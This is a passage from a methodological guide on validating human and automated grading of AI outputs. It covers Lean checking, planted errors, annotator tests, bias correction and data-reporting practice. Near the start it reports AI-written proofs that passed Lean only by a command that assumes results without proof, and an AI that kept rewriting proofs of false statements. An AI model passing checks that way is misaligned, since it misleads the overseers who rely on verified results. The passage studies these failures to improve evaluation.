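One alternative is to write the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. This avoids the errors graders make when they are tired or swayed by confident prose. But the computer only checks that the formal statement follows from its assumptions, so a person still has to check that the statement means what the mathematician intended.

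*AI4SLT* (2026) describes a project to formalise part of statistical learning theory in which three false statements survived several rounds of review by the AI that was writing the proofs. One of them used a rectangle as an upper limit for the area under a curve, which can fail if the curve both rises and falls. The AI could not prove the statements and kept proposing more drastic rewrites of the proofs until a person constructed counterexamples showing that the statements were false. Repeated reviews by the same model are likely to share its errors, just as graders with the same training share theirs.

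Formal checking can be wrong or misleading in other ways. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an audit that rejected 19 of 44 proofs that Lean had accepted, because they used a command that makes Lean assume a result without proof. It also describes a result in kinetic theory that Lean accepted but that a human reviewer noticed was only trivially true, because a class of objects it referred to contained only zero.

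Human and formal checks can catch each other's errors. *M2F* (2026) found a benchmark problem whose formal statement contradicted itself. Several leading language models had missed the contradiction, but experts found it using the record of Lean's failed attempts.

A failed formal check is weaker evidence than a successful one. *LeanPRM* (2026) used Lean to label proofs written in ordinary language, then had Claude Opus 5 review a sample of the labels. Claude disputed only one of 52 proofs labelled correct. But it judged 13 of 30 steps labelled as mathematical errors to be sound, mostly because only the translation into Lean had failed.

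Full tests play a similar role for code. The students in the study by Wen and colleagues approved 30% to 48% of the programs that failed the full tests, and those programs only had to solve self-contained problems. A long change to real software is harder to judge because a mistake may show only when the new code interacts with parts the grader has not read. Later use can reveal such mistakes, but slowly, and a part that few people use may stay broken unnoticed.

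### Helping graders check

Reference solutions need checking before graders rely on them. When Hosking and colleagues mixed the datasets' reference texts in with the models' outputs, crowd workers marked factual errors in 8.3% of the references, a higher rate than for any of the four models, so either the references or the workers were unreliable. Specialists who share a misconception can also leave an error in an answer key uncorrected, so it is best to confirm a solution by a different method, such as a numerical check or a search for counterexamples.

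Tools and time help graders only if they can find the difficult cases. In a pilot, the students judging programs wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, all with simple inputs, while the full test sets averaged 34. Giving graders harder tests may therefore help more than giving them extra time. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit, so their study can't show which helps more.

**Splitting a judgement into checkable claims** makes it harder for a good overall impression to hide an error. *FaithSieve* (2026), which splits proofs into small steps and checks them with Lean, sets two conditions that also make sense for human graders. Each check must cover the same step as the original argument, and the restated claim must mean the same as the original. For example, if the original claim is that all liquids expand when they freeze, a grader who confirms that water does has not confirmed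 the claim.

A checklist alone doesn't make the judgements independent, as the mismatched answers showed. To make them more independent, the evaluator can give each claim to a different person, who sees neither the rest of the answer nor how confident it sounds. If one grader has to judge everything, asking about errors first may still help. Hosking and colleagues found that overall scores tracked almost every kind of error more closely when graders had just looked for errors.

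Asking graders to review their own choices is a weak safeguard. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's preferences between two texts, and they failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Missing a swap is different from missing a factual error, since the two texts may have been about equally good. But graders are unlikely to correct a choice if they don't notice that it isn't theirs.

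### Planted errors and outcome checks

The evaluator can measure how much graders miss by inserting known errors into some outputs. Planted errors should be as hard to spot as real ones, unlike check items, which should be obvious. The evaluator needs to tell graders beforehand that some outputs contain planted errors, and to exclude those outputs from the model's score.

Suppose graders miss 30% of the planted errors and flag 20 real ones, which the evaluator confirms. If real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, graders catch 70% of them too, and the total number of real errors is about

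$$\frac{20}{1 - 0.30} \approx 29$$

So about nine real errors remain undetected. This estimate is uncertain when few errors are planted. If graders miss 6 of 20 planted errors, the 95% interval for the share they catch is about 48% to 85%, which implies roughly 23 to 42 real errors in total. If they miss 30 of 100, the range narrows to 26 to 33. Neither range accounts for chance variation in how many real errors the graders flagged.

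The assumption that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones matters even more. The students in the programming study missed 30% of the wrong programs from the original model but 48% of those from the trained one. An evaluator who planted errors from the original model and then found 20 wrong programs from the trained one would estimate a total of about 28, when there would actually be about 38. Planted errors should therefore come from recent models, for example from outputs in which experts have already found a mistake.

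It also helps to plant several kinds of error and estimate the number of each separately. Suppose graders catch 95% of planted arithmetic mistakes but only 45% of missing assumptions, or 70% overall if equal numbers of each were planted. If the 20 real errors they flag are 5 arithmetic mistakes and 15 missing assumptions, separate estimates give a total of about 39 real errors, while the overall rate gives about 29.

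Comparing two graders' findings may take less work than planting errors, but it doesn't account for errors that neither grader can see. Suppose Ann and Ben, working independently, each find 16 errors, and Ben finds about 80% of the ones Ann found. The evaluator might conclude that Ben catches about 80% of all errors, and therefore that there are about 20. But if there are another 20 errors that neither can see, the true total is about 40. Planted errors can reveal this blind spot if someone who doesn't share it writes them.

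In an outcome check, the evaluator takes a random sample of the outputs that graders passed and tests them without relying on the graders' judgement, by running the full tests, repeating the calculation or carrying out the plan. Unlike checks that use planted errors, this doesn't depend on how realistic the planted errors are. If 5 of 100 sampled outputs are wrong, about 50 of 1,000 passed outputs probably are too, with a 95% interval of roughly 22 to 112. Sampling only outputs that graders doubted would miss the errors that no grader suspected.

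## Using human grades to check automated graders

In 2026, a language model usually grades every output in an evaluation, and people grade a sample to check the model's grades. Comparing the two sets of grades can show whether the model is more lenient or stricter than people, and on which outputs. It can't reveal errors that the people and the model both make, because their grades agree in those cases.

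### Drawing and grading the sample

A sound check has six steps:

1. The evaluator draws a random sample of outputs from every model under test.
2. The evaluator adds extra outputs of kinds that are rare but important, such as dangerous answers.
3. People grade the sample without seeing the automated verdicts.
4. The evaluator uses some of these grades to improve the automated grader's prompt and keeps the rest for a final test.
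5. The evaluator compares the verdicts item by item, separately for each model and criterion, and for passes and fails.
6. The evaluator repeats the check whenever the grader changes or new models arrive.

When people check a larger share of flagged answers than unflagged ones, the results need weighting. Suppose an automated grader flags 100 of 10,000 answers as dangerous. People check all 100 and confirm that 60 are dangerous. They also check 400 random unflagged answers and find two dangerous ones. Among the answers people checked, the grader caught 60 of 62 dangerous ones, or 97%. But each of the 400 represents about 25 unflagged answers, so the grader probably missed about 50 dangerous answers and caught only 55%. This estimate is rough, because finding two in 400 is consistent with about 6 to 180 missed answers overall.

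Reusing the tuning items for the final test makes a grader look better than it is. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 100 items, and each prompt would agree with people 80% of the time in the long run. If the results were independent, the best prompt would typically reach about 87% by luck. *Best Practice*, guidance from a group of government evaluators called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, suggests as a starting point using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning an evaluation and 20% to 30% for the final run. With 300 human grades, that would leave 60 to 90 for the test. At 85% agreement on 75 items, the 95% interval is about 77% to 93%, so an evaluator with few human grades may want to keep more of them for the test.

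Some evaluators also run the automated grader several times to see whether it gives the same verdict each time. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) reports that 99.8% of the repeat runs at first returned stored copies of the earlier response, which made the graders look perfectly consistent.

### The alternative annotator test

An agreement figure alone doesn't settle whether a grader is good enough. Readers of GDPval, for example, can reasonably disagree about whether 65.7% agreement with experts is acceptable when experts agree with each other 70.8% of the time. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test with a yes-or-no answer:

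1. At least three people and the automated grader grade the same random items, usually 50 to 100.
2. The evaluator sets one person aside, say Ann, and compares how well Ann and the automated grader each match the remaining people on every item.
3. The evaluator calculates the share of items on which the automated grader matches them at least as well as Ann does, and the share on which Ann matches them at least as well as the automated grader. Ties count towards both.
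4. A significance test checks whether the automated grader's share is higher than Ann's share minus a margin. The margin allows for the higher cost of human grades. It is 20 percentage points if the people are experts, 15 if they are skilled and 10 if they are crowd workers.
5. The evaluator does the same for every other person and adjusts for the number of tests.
6. The automated grader passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

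Suppose that on 100 answers the automated grader is closer to the others on 12, Ann is closer on 15, and they tie on 73. Ties count for both, so the grader scores 85% and Ann scores 88%. If Ann is an expert, the margin is 20 points, and the grader easily beats the required 68%. If she is a crowd worker, the margin is 10 points, and the grader's 7-point lead over the required 78% could be luck on only 100 answers. The same grades can therefore produce a win or a loss, depending on the margin. The grader can win despite being slightly worse than Ann because a win means only that it is not much worse.

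Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. With simple prompts, no model passed on comparisons of chatbot conversations or on ratings of summaries, while almost all passed on four other datasets. On images of skin lesions, every model tested passed for features involving colour but did poorly on those involving shape, such as asymmetry. An evaluator should therefore test each criterion separately.

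The test treats the remaining people's grades as the standard. A grader that always gives the majority's verdict gets a perfect score, even when the majority is wrong. If three people and a model all wrongly mark "ice floats because of trapped air" as correct, the model passes. Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could also choose weak human graders to make a model look good, and they ask evaluators to publish the grades and how much the human graders agreed.

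The original test also needs the same people to grade all the items, which is rare in crowdsourcing. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human grades per item, replaces one with the automated grade, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. By default, the automated grader passes if the resulting increase in disagreement (one minus alpha) is reliably below 10%.

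In the main experiment, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations. The number rose to 95 when a model counted as passing if any of up to five prompting methods passed, though some of that rise may be luck, since each model had several tries. On one dataset of photographs with independently known labels, eight of the nine set-ups at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

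Passing the test means little when the human graders barely agree with each other, because the test permits a larger loss the more they disagree. In simulations, a grader that answered at random started to pass once the human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

### Two validations from November 2026

Two benchmark papers from November 2026 check automated graders in different ways. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) tests models on software engineering tasks that call for judgement, such as noticing a risk the request didn't mention. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) tests models on professional tasks that depend on drawings, charts and other visual material.

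| | sudo L7 | MKA |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between people | 85% | 99.8% |
| Agreement between automated grader and people | 85–86% | 96.2% |
| Sample | 293 verdicts on five tasks | Selected criteria on 50 tasks |
| People | Two software engineers | Three experts per task |
| Did people see automated verdicts? | Yes, where three graders were unanimous | No, they graded independently |
| Did the study test the grader that the benchmark uses? | No | Yes |

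The sudo L7 graders seem to do as well as a second engineer, but the comparison is weakened because both engineers saw the automated verdict whenever the three graders agreed, and then confirmed or overturned it. The second engineer didn't see the labels of the first, who served as the reference, but seeing the same verdicts could still have raised every agreement figure in the study. Suppose two engineers working without the verdicts would each reject 20% of them, independently of each other. They would agree with the graders on 80% of criteria and with each other on 68%. If seeing the verdicts halved each engineer's rejections to 10%, still independently, the figures would rise to 90% and 82%.

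GPT-6 Sol, the grader that produces the published sudo L7 scores, was not one of the three in the comparison. Heiner and colleagues chose it after an internal comparison in which, they say, it was on par with leading graders at a much lower price, but they don't publish its agreement figures.

Agreement on single criteria is also a poor guide to whether a grader gets the final score right. An attempt passes sudo L7 only if it meets all of the most important criteria, about six per task. If a grader wrongly failed 5% of the criteria that attempts had met, and made these mistakes independently, an attempt that met all six would pass only 74% of the time. The engineers also chose the better attempt in each of 15 pairs. The second engineer matched the reference on 14 pairs. GPT-6 Astra matched it on only nine (60%), although it had agreed on 86% of criteria. With so few pairs, the interval for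 Astra runs from 32% to 84%.

MKA's agreement is higher partly because its criteria state the expected value or property directly. Singh and colleagues kept only criteria with high weights, and they caution that the result may not apply to minor formatting checks. They also left out some passing checks on tasks where models had scored well. This probably lowered the agreement slightly, because the grader made more mistakes on criteria where the correct grade was a fail.

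Singh and colleagues describe the grader's 96.2% agreement with a person as 96.4% of the agreement between two people. The grader disagreed with a person 3.8% of the time, about 19 times as often as two people disagreed with each other (0.2%). For many purposes, 3.8% is still a low error rate.

The grader was more likely to pass a criterion that most experts failed (7.1%) than to fail one that most experts passed (2.1%). If these rates are the same for every model, a model that meets 70% of the criteria would score about 71%, and one that meets 40% would score about 43%. The models would stay in the same order, but the gap between them would shrink from 30 points to about 27.

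### How a displayed verdict sways people

Correcting a model's verdicts is quicker than grading from scratch, but people tend to settle on the first plausible answer they see (anchoring). *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) points out that people may therefore confirm automated labels that are plausible but wrong.

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep et al., 2025) gives some idea of how much people's grades change when they see a model's verdict first. In the TREC 2024 competition for systems that answer questions with citations, people judged whether a cited passage gave full, partial or no support to a sentence. They judged from scratch on 22 topics and saw GPT-4o's verdict first on 14 others.

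| | From scratch | Correcting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Exact agreement with GPT-4o | 56% | 72% |
| Cohen's kappa, calculated from the published counts | 0.33 | 0.57 |

The 16-point rise is probably not all anchoring, because the second set covered different topics and may have been easier. A better experiment would use the same sentences for everyone and randomly choose who sees the verdict. Some of the rise could also be real improvement, if GPT-4o drew people's attention to text they would have missed.

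The researchers sampled 537 cases in which GPT-4o and the original human judge disagreed, and had another person judge them from scratch. Among the cases that the original judge had also judged from scratch, the new judge agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original judge 31% of the time. The original judges had sometimes overlooked a supporting statement in the middle or at the end of a passage. However, these figures reflect one person's judgment and cover only disagreements, so they don't show how accurate GPT-4o was overall.

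A second model, Llama 3.1 405B, agreed with GPT-4o even more than the new person did (kappa of 0.60 versus 0.29). This is weaker evidence that GPT-4o was right, because the two models may share a tendency to choose the middle option. Thakur and colleagues found that both chose "partial support" for about half of these cases.

An evaluator can record people's grades before showing them the automated verdict, which gives some of the benefit of a second opinion without the anchoring.

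### Correcting a biased automated grader

An automated grader that gives scores that are too high on average can still be useful if the evaluator knows by how much. Prediction-powered inference estimates the grader's average error from the human-graded sample and subtracts it from the grader's average score across all outputs.

Suppose an automated grader passes 72% of 5,000 outputs. People also grade a random 200 of them. On those 200, the automated grader passes 70% and people pass 62%, so it is 8 points too generous. The corrected pass rate is

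$$72\% - (70\% - 62\%) = 64\%$$

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the formula for its uncertainty. If the grader passes a share $p$ of all $N$ outputs, disagrees with people on a share $d$ of the $n$ sampled ones, and is too generous by $b$, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N} + \frac{d - b^2}{n}}$$

With disagreement on 16% of the sample, this is

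$$\sqrt{\frac{0.72 \times 0.28}{5000} + \frac{0.16 - 0.08^2}{200}} \approx 0.028$$

or 2.8 points. The 200 human grades alone would give 62% with a standard error of 3.4 points. Reaching 2.8 points without the automated grader would take about 290 human grades, so the saving is real but modest. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 human grades, and grading another 50,000 outputs automatically would hardly reduce it. The uncorrected 72% has a standard error of only 0.6 points, which makes a wrong figure look very precise.

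A poor automated grader can make the estimate less precise than using the human grades alone. If the grader disagreed with people on 30% of the sample, the standard error would be 3.9 points. A refined version, PPI++, avoids this by giving the automated grades less weight when they are less informative. In the example with 16% disagreement, the best weight is about 0.67, which gives an estimate of 63.3% with a standard error of 2.6 points.

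Another approach estimates how often the grader passes good outputs and how often it fails bad ones, then uses those rates to estimate the true pass rate. In the example, the grader and people disagreed on 16% of outputs. Only the grader passed 24 of these, and only people passed the other eight. The grader therefore passes 94% of the outputs that people pass and fails 68% of those they fail. The resulting estimate of the true pass rate is 65%, with a standard error of 4.1 points. Chen and colleagues prove that this method is less precise than prediction-powered inference in large samples.

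Both methods need enough human grades. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which describes a software package for such corrections, sets a minimum of 15 human-graded items, because with very few human grades, prediction-powered inference can do worse than using those grades alone. This is a bare minimum, and in the example it would give a standard error of about 10 points. The sample also has to be random. If the evaluator added outputs that were likely to fail, those outputs have to count for less in the calculation.

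The correction for one model may be wrong for another. Suppose the grader passes 70% of model B's outputs, only 2 points above the true rate of 68%. An evaluator who reuses the first model's 8-point correction gets 62%. Model B then appears 2 points worse than the first model, whose true rate is 64%, although it is 4 points better.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a reversal of this kind in real data. It measured grader quality as the share of right answers a grader passes minus the share of wrong answers it passes, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when it graded answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. Using the same correction for both models on these questions gave a confident result in favour of the wrong one. Fiedler recommends measuring the grader's quality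 separately for each model before sharing any correction between them.

### Automated graders that favour their own family

One reason an automated grader may treat models differently is self-preference, a tendency to rate its own outputs, or those of related models, more highly than they deserve. Suppose people pass 60% of the outputs from each of two models, while a grader from the same family as the first model passes 68% of that model's outputs and 62% of the other's. The grader exceeds the human pass rate by 8 points for the related model and 2 points for the other, a difference of 6 points.

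Without human grades, it is hard to tell a model's self-preference from a correct judgment that its own answer is better. Researchers often use other models as the reference instead of people. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), the combined verdicts of three models gave one system a win rate of 66%, close to the 63% that people gave it, but the models and people agreed on only 74% of individual comparisons. In *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), people agreed with the reference models on 80.2% of all cases, but on only 43.8% of those labelled as biased. Many of the choices labelled as biased may therefore have been reasonable.

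The sudo L7 and MKA papers both discuss whether an automated grader favours models from its own developer. For MKA, Singh and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna as the grader to avoid favouring Google's Gemini. They see no sign that it favoured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, because Astra came last of the four models tested. But Astra might have done even worse with a neutral grader. The sudo L7 grader is also from OpenAI, and Heiner and colleagues note that three Claude models still ranked above OpenAI's. That shows self-preference didn't decide the top places, though it could have affected the places below. Human grades for each model would settle whether either grader favoured OpenAI's models.

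Like other systematic errors, such a bias doesn't shrink as the evaluator grades more items. Anand's analysis of 350,000 automated judgements found that graders from different model families disagreed about twice as much as graders from the same family, so a panel of related models is less independent than its size suggests. Asking graders to pick the better of two outputs, instead of scoring each one, nearly eliminated their differences over particular systems. But it introduced an order bias, with systems winning 8.6 percentage points more often when their output came first. Evaluators who use this format should show each pair in both orders.

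### When the automated grader may be better than the people

A perfect grader would agree only 85% of the time with a person who grades 85% of outputs correctly, while a worse grader that made all the same mistakes as that person would agree 100% of the time. Low agreement therefore becomes harder to interpret as automated graders improve.

Prediction-powered inference has the same limit. The corrected 64% estimates the share of outputs that human graders would pass. If they misgraded some of the 200, that share differs from the share that should pass.

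The evaluator can investigate by sending the disagreements to an expert, with both verdicts and the reasons for them but without saying which came from a person. Suppose that, of the 32 disagreements in the example, the expert sides with the automated grader on 15 of the 24 outputs that only it passed and on four of the eight that only people passed. If both were right wherever they agreed, the automated grader is correct on 93.5% of the sample and people on 90.5%. The sample's true pass rate is then 67.5%, so the grader is only 2.5 points too generous, and the corrected result for all 5,000 outputs rises from 64% to 69.5%.

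As in other adjudication, the expert should also check a random sample of outputs on which people and the grader agreed, and rely on outcome checks where possible. A persuasive explanation from the automated grader could sway an expert, just as a displayed verdict sways other people.

People and models can also make different mistakes, in which case using both is better than replacing one with the other. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), people labelled what short texts revealed about the speaker, and saw the model's labels only after making their own first judgement. The model's labels included some cases they had overlooked, such as an Italian speaker who complains that a dish doesn't look vegetarian.

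Whether an automated grader can be better than people depends on the criterion. A model may well judge whether an explanation of why ice floats is correct more reliably than three graders without a chemistry degree, but it can only predict whether twelve-year-olds will understand the explanation.

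## Reporting, releasing and reusing human data

A check of an automated grader against human grades is only as reliable as those grades. Outsiders can judge the grades only from what the evaluator publishes, and many evaluators publish too little.

### What published studies leave out

Mei and colleagues audited computational linguistics papers in which people evaluated long texts written by models. They started with 9,172 papers from five conference series between 2023 and 2025. Keyword searches and a majority vote of three language models left 1,891 that seemed to include such an evaluation. The team drew 356 of these from 2024 and 2025, confirmed that 284 included one, and checked each of the 284 for 20 details that matter for repeating the evaluation.

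The median paper reported 7 of the 20 details. Five papers reported more than 13, and none reported all 20. Some details don't apply to every study, but Mei and colleagues would expect most papers to report 15 or 16.

| Detail | Papers that gave it |
|---|---|
| Qualities the graders judged | 98% |
| Number of outputs graded | 85% |
| Number of graders | 77% |
| Recruitment platform | 35% |
| Method of settling disagreements | About 30% |
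| Pay | 29% |
| Limitations of the human evaluation | 19% |
| Ethics review | 11% |
| Statistical measures, such as confidence intervals | 9% |
| Filtering of poor-quality grades | 6% |
| Power analysis to justify the sample size | 0% |

Useful information is probably scarcer than these figures suggest, because they include even vague information. The figure for filtering is also ambiguous, since the other 94% of evaluators may have kept every grade, or some may have dropped grades without mentioning it, which would be worse.

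The lack of power analysis matters because the studies were small. Among papers that gave the numbers, the medians were 170 outputs and three graders. If each output were a single comparison between two models, with no ties, a study of that size would have a 90% chance of detecting a difference only if the better model's true win rate was at least 62%.

Reports of human baselines are also often incomplete. *HumanVQA* reviewed the papers that introduced 101 benchmarks in VLMEvalKit, a toolkit for testing models that interpret images. A language model helped find the relevant passages, and the researchers checked every entry. Fifty-two papers had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score but not the number of participants, so readers can't tell how uncertain the score is. Only one paper gave the screen resolution.

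*HumanVQA* notes that studies with missing details may still have been careful, so readers should treat their scores as unverified rather than wrong.

### Reporting templates

Evaluators can use a template to make sure they report the important details. *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2025) is the latest version of the Human Evaluation Datasheet, a form for experiments in which people judge the output of language systems. *STREAM (ChemBio)* covers chemical and biological benchmarks in developers' model reports. Gebru and colleagues (2018) proposed datasheets for datasets, which are for anyone who releases data.

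| Topic | HEDS 3.0 | STREAM | Datasheets for datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graders | Number, expertise, pay, recruitment, training and any ties to the researchers | Who they were, how they graded and how far they agreed | Who collected or labelled the data, and their pay |
| Human baseline | Not designed for one | Participants, recruitment, scores and differences from the model's test | Not covered |
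| Sample | Selection of outputs and power analysis, with a link to the code | Number of items and runs, and the uncertainty of the results | Number of records and how the creators sampled them |
| Consent and upkeep | A section on ethics | Not among the criteria | Consent, withdrawal, corrections and maintenance |

HEDS has the most detailed questions about grading. Evaluators have to link to the form that graders saw and state whether any of the researchers were also graders. For each criterion, they report how far graders agreed with each other and with their own earlier grades. Belz and Thomson recommend completing the datasheet before the experiment to put the plan on record, as part of preregistration. Readers can then see what changed. The datasheet is long, but a tool turns the answers into an appendix for the paper.

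STREAM has 28 criteria, each scored as one point, half a point or zero. A detail counts only if it is in the model report itself, so a report gets no credit for a human baseline described only in the benchmark's original paper. The standard measures only the quality of reporting, so a report on a badly flawed evaluation can still get full marks.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports from spring 2025 with STREAM. All three developers gave several of the details STREAM recommends, but many details were reported inconsistently and a few were missing from every report.

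### A filled-in example

Good reporting does not have to take up much space. A paper on an invented study could include this paragraph:

> We compared explanations of school science from model A (March 2026 version) and model B (June 2026 version). We drew 300 questions at random from 2,400 that pupils aged 11 to 13 had sent to a homework website. If about 12% of pairs are ties, as in our pilot, this sample gives a 90% chance of detecting a 60% win rate. We recruited thirty science teachers, none of whom we knew, through a teachers' association. They judged which answer would teach a 12-year-old more. After a tutorial with six practice pairs, each teacher graded 12 pairs in random order, without model names. We paid each teacher $50 for the session, which took a median of 60 minutes. Our university's ethics board approved the study, and the teachers agreed to the release of their grades.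 Following a preregistered rule, we replaced two other teachers who had failed at least two of four check pairs. Teachers preferred B in 152 pairs and A in 112, and called 36 ties. B therefore won 58% of decisive comparisons (95% interval 51% to 64%, from resampling teachers), or 57% if we include the two excluded teachers. Sixty pairs had a second grader, who agreed with the first on 43 (72%, Krippendorff's alpha 0.52). Teachers did not look up facts, so some of the preferred answers may contain errors. We have released the individual grades, times, instructions and excluded data.

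Reported numbers should come straight from the data, because people make mistakes when copying them by hand. Mei and colleagues offer a paragraph about their own audit as a template. It gives agreement on yes-or-no questions as 73%, with a kappa of 0.54, but their methods section gives 81% and 0.51. The figures may come from different rounds of grading, though the paper doesn't explain the difference.

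A reader with only a few minutes should look for these details first:

1. Who the people were, how many took part and how the evaluator found them.
2. For a baseline, whether people and the model had the same items, tools, time and scoring. For grades, what the graders saw and what the instructions told them to judge.
3. How many people, items and grades the evaluator left out, and whether the rule for doing so predates the results.
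4. The number of different items, as well as the number of grades, and an interval for the main result.
5. How far graders agreed on each criterion before they discussed anything.

If the first two are missing, the reader doesn't know what the result means, however precise it is.

### How many studies can be repeated

The most direct way to check whether a human evaluation is reliable is to repeat it with new people. The ReproHum project set out to repeat published studies of language systems, but first had to find studies that could be repeated. For *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) searched papers published from 2018 to 2022 at a leading conference and in a leading journal.

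| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Paper contains the phrases "human evaluation" and "participants" | 177 |
| It reports a new human evaluation that would be practical to repeat | 116 |
| An author replied to the team's emails | 45 |
| The author supplied enough information to continue | 20 |
| The team had all the details it needed for at least one experiment | 15 |

The team considered a study impractical to repeat if it needed rare specialists such as doctors or if graders' pay would exceed $2,000. Fewer than 5% of the 116 papers gave enough public information for someone else to repeat the study. When authors replied but couldn't help, the most common reason was that they had left their jobs, usually as graduate students, and the files no longer existed.

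Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) found a similar result in a second sample, reported in *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*. Of 20 papers picked at random from a larger set, only one had made public both the outputs that graders judged and the form those graders filled in.

The project chose six experiments to repeat from the 15 usable papers, then found flaws in five of the six. The flaws included faulty scripts, reporting mistakes and researchers intervening by hand while an experiment was running. The researchers who ran these experiments had kept their files and were willing to share them, so there is little reason to expect fewer flaws in the other studies. *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (2024) recommends preregistration, better code, more piloting and correcting errors after publication.

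### How often the results hold

Belz and colleagues reviewed the repetitions of human evaluations published by 2022 and found none that ranked the systems in the same order as the original on every criterion.

The latest results are better. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports eight new repetitions of six experiments. In five of them, every pair of systems kept the same order as before. The table shows an example of an experiment that kept its order and another in which the order changed.

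| What people judged | System | Original | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability of questions and answers about children's stories (1 to 5) | Human-written | 4.95 | 4.38 |
| | New system | 4.71 | 3.85 |
| | Older system | 4.08 | 3.14 |
| Scientific definitions in which both graders found an error | SVM | 16% | 57% |
| | GeDi | 33% | 51% |
| | DExperts | 67% | 54% |

In the readability experiment, the second group of graders was much harsher but preferred the same systems. In the definitions experiment, a large difference between systems almost disappeared. Each version had only two graders, who could look facts up online, so differences in how thoroughly they checked could have had a large effect.

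The organisers then had language models grade the same definitions. The models found errors in 25%, 35% and 85% of them, in the same order as the original study, and the organisers concluded that the original was probably closer to the truth. This is weak evidence, because the models may make the same mistakes as the original graders and may have been trained on the original results, which had been public since 2022.

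Belz and colleagues also measured how much scores changed between versions of an experiment, using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean), corrected for small samples. They call values up to about 10 good, values up to about 30 medium and anything higher poor. By that standard, 8 of the 26 experiments repeated between 2023 and 2025 reproduced well, 13 moderately and 5 poorly. Published studies as a whole would probably reproduce less well, because the project could repeat only experiments whose authors supplied the necessary details.

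Experiments with more graders and fewer answer options tended to reproduce better. Experiments that compared outputs also reproduced better, with an average coefficient of 16, than those that scored outputs one at a time, which averaged 23. The two worst results came from experiments in which graders counted things, such as factual errors in a text. Such counts may be close to zero, so even a small change is a large percentage of the mean. These patterns don't prove a cause, because the experiments differed in many ways.

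### What to release

When a repetition gives a different result, researchers need the original grades to find out why. Loakman and Lin (2024), in *ReproHum #0087-01*, had people again rank explanations from a fact-checking study. They could also reanalyse the original raw results, and both analyses supported the original conclusions. Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser, in *ReproHum #0927-03*, could not reproduce a study of the fluency of generated texts. Their participants showed a stronger preference for one system's text, but the researchers did not have the original participants' individual responses, so they couldn't check whether most of those participants had answered differently or only a few.

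An evaluator should release as much of the following as privacy allows.

| What to release | What others can do with it | Main risk | Safer form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer or grade, with an item number | Recalculate scores, agreement and intervals | It exposes a person's mistakes | No names or detailed profiles |
| Grader numbers | Find harsh graders and resample people | A platform's worker number can link someone to other studies | New random numbers for each dataset |
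| Times | Look for careless work and estimate task length | Clock times reveal someone's routine | Durations only |
| Instructions and screenshots | Repeat the study | They can reveal private test items | Invented examples |
| Excluded data, with reasons | Check whether the exclusions changed the result | It can label someone a cheat | Broad categories of reasons |
| Written comments | Find out why graders disagreed | They may mention names or employers | Edited comments, or access on request |

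*HumanVQA* plans an unusually full release. It would include every trial with its viewing condition, response and reaction time, the models' outputs, the analysis code and the experiment itself, so other researchers could run the same experiment on new questions.

### Privacy and consent

Removing names doesn't make data anonymous. Suppose an evaluator releases the grades of 40 pharmacists along with each one's gender, age group (one of five) and region (one of eight). If all 80 possible combinations are equally likely, about 24 of the pharmacists will have one that nobody else in the data shares. A colleague who knows that one of them took part could then find every mistake that person made. If the evaluator releases only gender and one of two age groups, about ten pharmacists share each combination.

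The evaluator can still publish the number of pharmacists from each region as a separate total. If the study compares groups, for example to see whether members of a minority find a joke unsafe, the released grades have to show each grader's group, but they don't also need to show age and region.

People should agree to the release of their data before they start. Someone who is happy to take part in a study may not want strangers to download their answers or companies to train models on them, so the consent form should have a separate question about each. It should give a date after which people can no longer withdraw their data, because nobody can recall copies that others have downloaded. If some people refuse, the evaluator can release everyone else's data and report the results with and without those who refused.

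Some data can't be public. STREAM recommends that developers leave hazardous details out of their reports but share them with an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. The same arrangement works for personal data. An outside researcher could repeat the analysis in confidence and publish a statement on whether the numbers were correct.

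### Keeping test items out of training data

Publishing test items and answers makes a study easier to repeat, but future models may learn the answers in training. Suppose a model would get 60% on new items but has memorised the answers to 30% of a published test. Its score on that test is

$$0.30 + 0.70 \times 0.60 = 72\%$$

If people who have never seen the test average 65%, they do better than the model on new items but worse on the published ones.

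Human grades can leak too. Suppose an automated grader would agree with people on 75% of new outputs but has memorised their published grades for 30% of the outputs in a dataset. Its agreement on that dataset would be 82.5%, so an evaluator who checked the grader there would overestimate how well it agrees with people on new outputs.

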